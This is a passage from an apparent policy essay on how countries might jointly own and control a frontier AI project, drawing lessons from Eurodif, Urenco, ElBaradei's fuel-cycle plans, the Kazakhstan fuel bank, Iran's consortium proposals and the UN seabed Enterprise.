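| Network access to a model in the United States | They lose access at once, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 | One place, if the model runs at a single site |
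| A working copy in every member country | Each country continues with its own | Every member country |

### Which inequalities engineering can remove

The power to stop a model is the easiest to share. New Zealand could hold a key and help block misuse without owning a data centre, but the host country could remove that power by breaking the hardware's security.

Keeping a model running is harder. As Asad and colleagues note, no chip can guarantee service against someone who controls the power switch. But the allies could protect themselves as a group if they stored encrypted copies abroad and had chips there that could read them. Any six of the eight could then restart the model without the United States. They would also need their own trained staff, and the treaty would have to provide for all of this in advance. MacAskill's draft provides only for the location of the machines and leaves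 out the kill switches and the divided weights.

The same arrangement would do little for countries outside the founding group. Kenya would have no share of the key and probably no suitable data centre, so it would depend on the goodwill of whichever founders were running the model. The project could give Kenya a copy of the model, but the project would then have to trust Kenya, and every other country with a copy, to keep the model safe and use it as agreed.

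Engineers also can't do much about what the United States already has outside the project. Its companies design most of the world's AI chips and employ many of the people who know how to train frontier models. If a shared project broke up and everyone had to start again, the United States would probably rebuild first, even if it had only one of the nine keys.

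## Shared ownership in practice: uranium enrichment and deep-sea mining

Nobody has run an international AI developer, but governments have offered countries shares in other technologies they lacked, most openly in uranium enrichment and deep-sea mining. There are few such cases, most involve the same technology, and a ban on national work never took effect in any of them, so they cannot show whether a pooled monopoly would last. They are better evidence of what a weaker country gets when it owns part of something that a stronger one controls.

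Uranium enrichment, like frontier AI, has both harmless and dangerous uses, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need about 3.5 per cent, and bombs usually need 90 per cent or more. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report for the IAEA, explains that producing reactor fuel takes 60 per cent of the work needed for a bomb. The centrifuges needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. A country with its own plant is therefore not far from being able to make a bomb, while a country without one depends on foreign suppliers for its fuel.

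### Eurodif: a tenth of the plant and none of the fuel

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build an enrichment plant in France. The plant belonged to Eurodif, a consortium of France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future supplies.

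Iran held its stake in Eurodif through a French-Iranian company called Sofidif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists the shareholdings. Sofidif owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, and Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which gave Iran 10 per cent of Eurodif. France owned the rest of Sofidif and 28 per cent of Eurodif directly, or 43 per cent of Eurodif in all.

France also kept the technology to itself. The IAEA expert group considered this a disadvantage for the other shareholders, who might have to approve a change of technology without seeing a detailed assessment of its risks. Members of MAGIC, the proposed AI consortium, could face the same difficulty judging whether a system was safe to release, since few of them would see the consortium's most advanced research.

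The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back, and French companies demanded compensation. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers a 1989 ruling on whether the companies could seize the loan repayments. The two sides settled in 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in total. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so in real terms Iran got back around three fifths of what it had lent.

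By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the 1991 settlement they gave it no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium. The shares paid dividends until February 2007, when France blocked the payments under UN sanctions. A spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that owned most of Eurodif, said Iran had never received a gram of enriched uranium from France (Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009)).

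The record of Eurodif is more mixed than Iranian officials suggest when they cite it as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. Iran cancelled first, and France could cite the contract in its defence. Eurodif also supplied its European partners reliably. Italy even had to pay for its share of the fuel after its nuclear programme slowed and it needed less.

Still, a plant in Iran would have survived the change of government, while its share in a French plant became a financial claim that France could freeze. The free equity in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would leave countries outside the project in much the same position, with a claim on profits but no machines of their own.

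### Urenco: three owners who already had centrifuges

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared enrichment on far more equal terms. Their company, Urenco, grew out of a treaty they signed in Almelo in 1970. Managers run the business, and a committee of the three governments decides political matters such as secrecy, where to build major plants and which customers are suitable. Sales to other countries need unanimous agreement, so each government can veto them.

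Urenco's three partners were roughly equal before they joined. Each had invested heavily in its own centrifuge and did not want to abandon it for a common design, so in 1974 they agreed to keep developing their designs separately. At first they planned to split the cost of every plant equally. They later moved to two-thirds national ownership of each plant, then to 90 per cent, and finally put all the plants back under a single owner. Urenco therefore shows that equals can share a sensitive technology, with some difficulty, but not that sharing makes unequal countries equal. The IAEA group thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had the know-how, and Eurodif's suited those that did not.

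Since 1993 Urenco has divided the work so that no partner can easily do without the others. Britain designs the plants, the Netherlands makes the centrifuges, and Germany does the research. A country may leave with a year's notice and could keep its existing plant running, but it would struggle to build new centrifuges.

An AI project could divide its expertise in a similar way, for example by putting chip design, training and safety research in different countries. A country that seized a finished model could still use it, but would have trouble developing the next one. This would constrain the United States less, because its companies already do all three.

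The most damaging leak of enrichment technology also came from Urenco. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and had access to centrifuge designs. He took them to Pakistan, which based its enrichment programme on them, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran, which got no enriched uranium from the plant it partly owned, based its first centrifuges on the designs stolen from Urenco, which it had never joined.

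Outsiders now get Urenco's technology as "black boxes". The manufacturer makes and installs sealed centrifuges, and the customer runs the plant but may not open the machines or learn how to copy them. France accepted these terms when it replaced Eurodif's old plant, which used far more electricity than centrifuges do. Urenco's plant in New Mexico needed an agreement with the US government on how secret information could enter and leave the country.

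France has its own nuclear weapons and a long history in enrichment, so buying sealed machines was not a sign of inferior status. It had also protected itself by buying half of the company that makes them. A country with neither advantage would be more vulnerable if the supplier stopped sending replacements. A country that owns AI chips but cannot see the model running on them would be vulnerable in the same way, since someone else decides whether it gets the next model.

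### Shared plants for everyone, or only for newcomers?

Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, wanted to go much further than either consortium. In 2003 he proposed putting enrichment under multinational control, along with reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The following year he appointed the expert group, which compared three kinds of arrangement:

- guarantees of fuel or services, with no shared ownership of plants
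- the conversion of existing national plants into multinational ones
- new plants that several countries would build and own together

The group recommended all of these, but only as voluntary arrangements. Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, so a rule that only multinational bodies could enrich uranium would change the treaty's bargain. The group thought states without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to every state and the nuclear powers had taken further steps towards disarmament.

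ElBaradei's full plan would have met the first of these conditions. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the plan's three stages. Countries would first get assurances of fuel supply, then all new enrichment and reprocessing would come under multilateral control, and finally existing plants would too. No country would then have had a national enrichment plant. That is very close to a pooled monopoly, though there could have been several multinational operators.

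The problem was that countries without plants would give up the right to build them in the second stage, while countries with plants would give up nothing until the third. ElBaradei told an interviewer that the world should "just stop now, not add to the problem" and then look at existing facilities (Arms Control Today's *Tackling the Nuclear Dilemma*). He was sincere about the third stage, and still described converting every existing plant as the "final step" in The Korea Times (2010), but he had no power to make any country do it. UNIDIR found that no country with the technology had shown any inclination to seriously discuss converting its plants. If the process had stalled after the second stage, countries would have been permanently divided into suppliers and customers.

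Many of the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the main Cold War alliances, suspected that this division was the aim. They had some evidence, since in 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed denying enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. Bush dropped the idea after other governments objected, including some that exported nuclear technology, but the suspicion lasted. A South African ambassador later insisted that no multilateral scheme should "even hint" that countries ought to give up their rights under Article IV.

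Some of the objectors were also defending their own enrichment plants. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, four of the most prominent, would have lost national control of theirs under the last stage of ElBaradei's plan. But Egypt and Malaysia also objected, though they had no enrichment plants.

It also mattered who wrote the proposals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences observed that supplier states had made all the proposals for multinational plants and that customers had shown limited interest, partly because the ordinary fuel market worked well. The Gulf Cooperation Council's proposal for a Middle Eastern consortium was an exception, since none of its members enriched uranium. Most of today's proposals for shared AI development come from British and American researchers. Countries without frontier developers might be similarly suspicious of them, although MAGIC, unlike ElBaradei's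 plan, would close the leaders' projects at the start.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The least demanding proposal made the most progress. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power reactors. The vote was 28 to 0, with six abstentions, and Pakistan did not vote. Donors had pledged about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation. Kazakhstan offered to host the bank at a metal plant in Oskemen, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019.

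A country that loses its fuel supply for political reasons and cannot find another seller may buy from the bank at the market price. It must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and have no unresolved case against it, but it doesn't have to give up enrichment. Iran's representative to the IAEA nevertheless warned that the bank would lead to "nuclear apartheid", the phrase that Jaswant Singh had used to defend India's bomb. The objection was unfair as a description of the bank's terms but made more sense as a prediction, because suppliers could more easily argue that nobody else needed an enrichment plant once a fuel bank existed.

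The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor and only about 1 per cent of what the world's reactors use in a year. It could supply one customer facing a boycott, but not ten. Because Kazakhstan has no access to the open ocean, the bank also depends on transit agreements that the IAEA had to negotiate with Russia and China.

An AI equivalent of a nuclear fuel bank might hold spare computing power and a copy of a recent model for countries whose access had been cut off. The same model could serve many countries at once, since running it does not use it up. But it would soon be out of date unless leading developers kept supplying new ones, whereas reactor fuel remains useful for years. Giving a country the model's weights would also be riskier than selling it a batch of fuel.

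### A joint plant with Iran, but on whose soil?

By 2025 Iran had thousands of its own centrifuges and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need. On 11 May its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed an enrichment consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement (RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*). Global Village Space's *Iran offers nuclear partnership to UAE and Saudi Arabia* describes an earlier version by outside experts, in which the two Gulf states would provide money and own shares, and their engineers would have access to Iranian facilities. Iran would be the host and hold the technology, as France had in Eurodif, but it would let its partners see more than France had.

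The United States was also willing to discuss a consortium, but not one that enriched uranium in Iran. Omani and Saudi officials suggested an island in the Persian Gulf, so that Iran could say it was still enriching and the Americans could say it was not doing so on Iranian soil. According to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of their own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm, which would have defeated the purpose of the compromise for Washington. On 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that ending enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, 2025, *Island vibes*).

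Both sides had reasonable fears about who would physically control the plant. If it were in Iran, the government could expel the foreign staff and use it to make material for a bomb. The IAEA group had identified this risk for any shared plant, though it thought a multinational staff would help deter the host country. If the plant were abroad, Iran could lose access to it, as it had with Eurodif. Giving Saudi Arabia and the Emirates shares in the plant would not remove either danger.

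Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that June. Responsible Statecraft argued afterwards that a consortium had become the most promising solution, because it would let Iran keep enriching and let its neighbours see what it was doing. It might also protect Iran from attack. In February 2026 Iran reportedly offered, among other concessions, to make its enrichment part of a regional consortium based in Iran, while President Trump demanded no enrichment at all (Al-Monitor's *US, Iran resume nuclear talks as Trump ratchets up war threats* (2026)).

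At talks in Geneva on 26 February, Iran proposed to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to supply research reactors. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, instead offered free fuel for those reactors. By Witkoff's account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich. In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026) thinks the refusal should have surprised nobody, because Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right and had little reason to trust an American promise. The United States had left the previous nuclear agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying with it.

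Iran turned down all the free fuel its reactors needed because accepting it meant giving up permission to enrich uranium. Some of its reasons may have been military, since enrichment would have kept it close to a bomb and free fuel would not. Still, the refusal suggests that benefits alone may not win a country's consent.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days after the Geneva talks. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Under the draft, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

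The United States and Iran missed the August deadline for a final agreement. In November Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Iran also sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*). By early December Araghchi had softened slightly, saying that confidence-building measures could open technical talks on those demands (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). The two governments had still not agreed on a consortium or a site for one.

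| | Permission | Votes | Custody | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | Partners could still build their own plants | By shareholding; Iran had 10% and France the largest share | France held the plant and the technology | Fuel for European partners; repayment and later frozen dividends for Iran |
| Urenco | Partners enrich through a joint company | A veto for each of three governments | Each partner has a plant; the know-how is divided | Fuel and profits for partners; fuel or sealed machines for customers |
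| ElBaradei's full plan | In the end, no purely national plants | Left open | Plants could stay where they were, under multilateral control | Assured fuel for countries in good standing |
| Kazakhstan fuel bank | Unchanged | The IAEA's 35-member board set the rules | The IAEA owns the fuel; Kazakhstan stores it | Emergency fuel at the market price |
| Iran's consortium proposal | Iran keeps enriching, with partners | Not settled | Iran would host; the US objected | Fuel or profits for members; terms not settled |

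### The Enterprise: a mining company for all countries

The most ambitious attempt at shared ownership concerned the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of it are covered in potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Only a few companies, nearly all from rich countries, had any chance of collecting them.

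Developing countries at first wanted an international authority to have the sole right to mine the deep seabed. This would have been a pooled monopoly, though they wanted it for fairness, not safety. The United States wanted the authority to license companies. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered a compromise in which companies would mine alongside an international mining company.

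The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this system in 1982 and called the international company the Enterprise. It would belong to the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, whose members are the parties to the convention. The Enterprise could mine, transport, process and sell minerals. To give it good sites, the convention required a company applying for a licence to explore an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, so a company that made one part worse risked being left with it.

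The same rule could work for AI chips, which a company could sort into two equal batches, but not for model weights, because the company could copy them before handing any over.

The Enterprise also needed money and equipment to mine its sites, so the convention provided for both. Member states would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its debts for the other half. If it could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, licensed companies had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms.

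The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the United States voted against it. President Reagan objected to the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production, and thought the United States would have too little influence over decisions. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries, which could create the Enterprise but could not afford to build it a mine.

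A second agreement, adopted in July 1994, rewrote the terms to bring in the industrial countries.

| | 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The Enterprise mines alongside licensed companies, with limits on total production | The Enterprise must begin with joint ventures; the production limits are gone |
| Votes | Council majorities of two thirds or three quarters, or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds, unless most of any one chamber objects |
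| Custody | Companies must sell the Enterprise technology it cannot buy elsewhere | The Enterprise must buy technology on the market or get it from partners |
| Benefits | Shared among all countries, with special regard for developing ones | The same promise, but no duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine |

The new voting rule gave industrial countries much of the influence Reagan had wanted. The Authority's council has 36 members, so under a plain two-thirds rule it would take 13 to block a decision. The 1994 agreement divides members into chambers, and a majority of any chamber can block a decision. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters each have a chamber of four, and the developing countries elected to the remaining seats form another. Three large investors can therefore stop something that the other 33 members support. Developing countries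 can also block decisions as a group, but they need far more votes.

The agreement also guarantees a seat among the consumers to the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in November 1994, which was the United States. Like the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, the rule uses a fixed date to determine who is privileged. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it, so the country has not yet taken the seat.

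The Enterprise has hardly existed outside these documents. The Authority's secretariat carries out the Enterprise's functions until the council decides that the Enterprise can operate independently, and the council had not done so by 2025. Nobody had mined the international seabed commercially by then either, so there were no profits to share.

Developing countries did get the right to sponsor companies that explore the reserved sites. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru can earn fees and perhaps royalties, but the company has the ships, the engineers and most of the potential profit. China and Singapore also sponsor companies exploring reserved sites, so the rule has helped some richer countries as well.

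In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without the Authority's approval. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. The United States could bypass the Authority because it had never joined the convention, although most other governments hold that nobody may mine the international seabed outside the convention's rules.

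The Enterprise is an imperfect test of shared ownership, because seabed mining has never looked profitable enough to attract much investment. A joint AI developer would find investors far more easily, but governments would fight harder over who controlled it. The bargaining in 1994 may be the better guide. The industrial countries could hold out for new terms because they lost little by staying outside and the Enterprise could not start without their money and technology. MAGIC would be in the Enterprise's position if its members founded it before the United States and China had agreed to stop their own projects. The leading states could keep developing AI while the consortium waited for chips, and they could set their own terms for joining.
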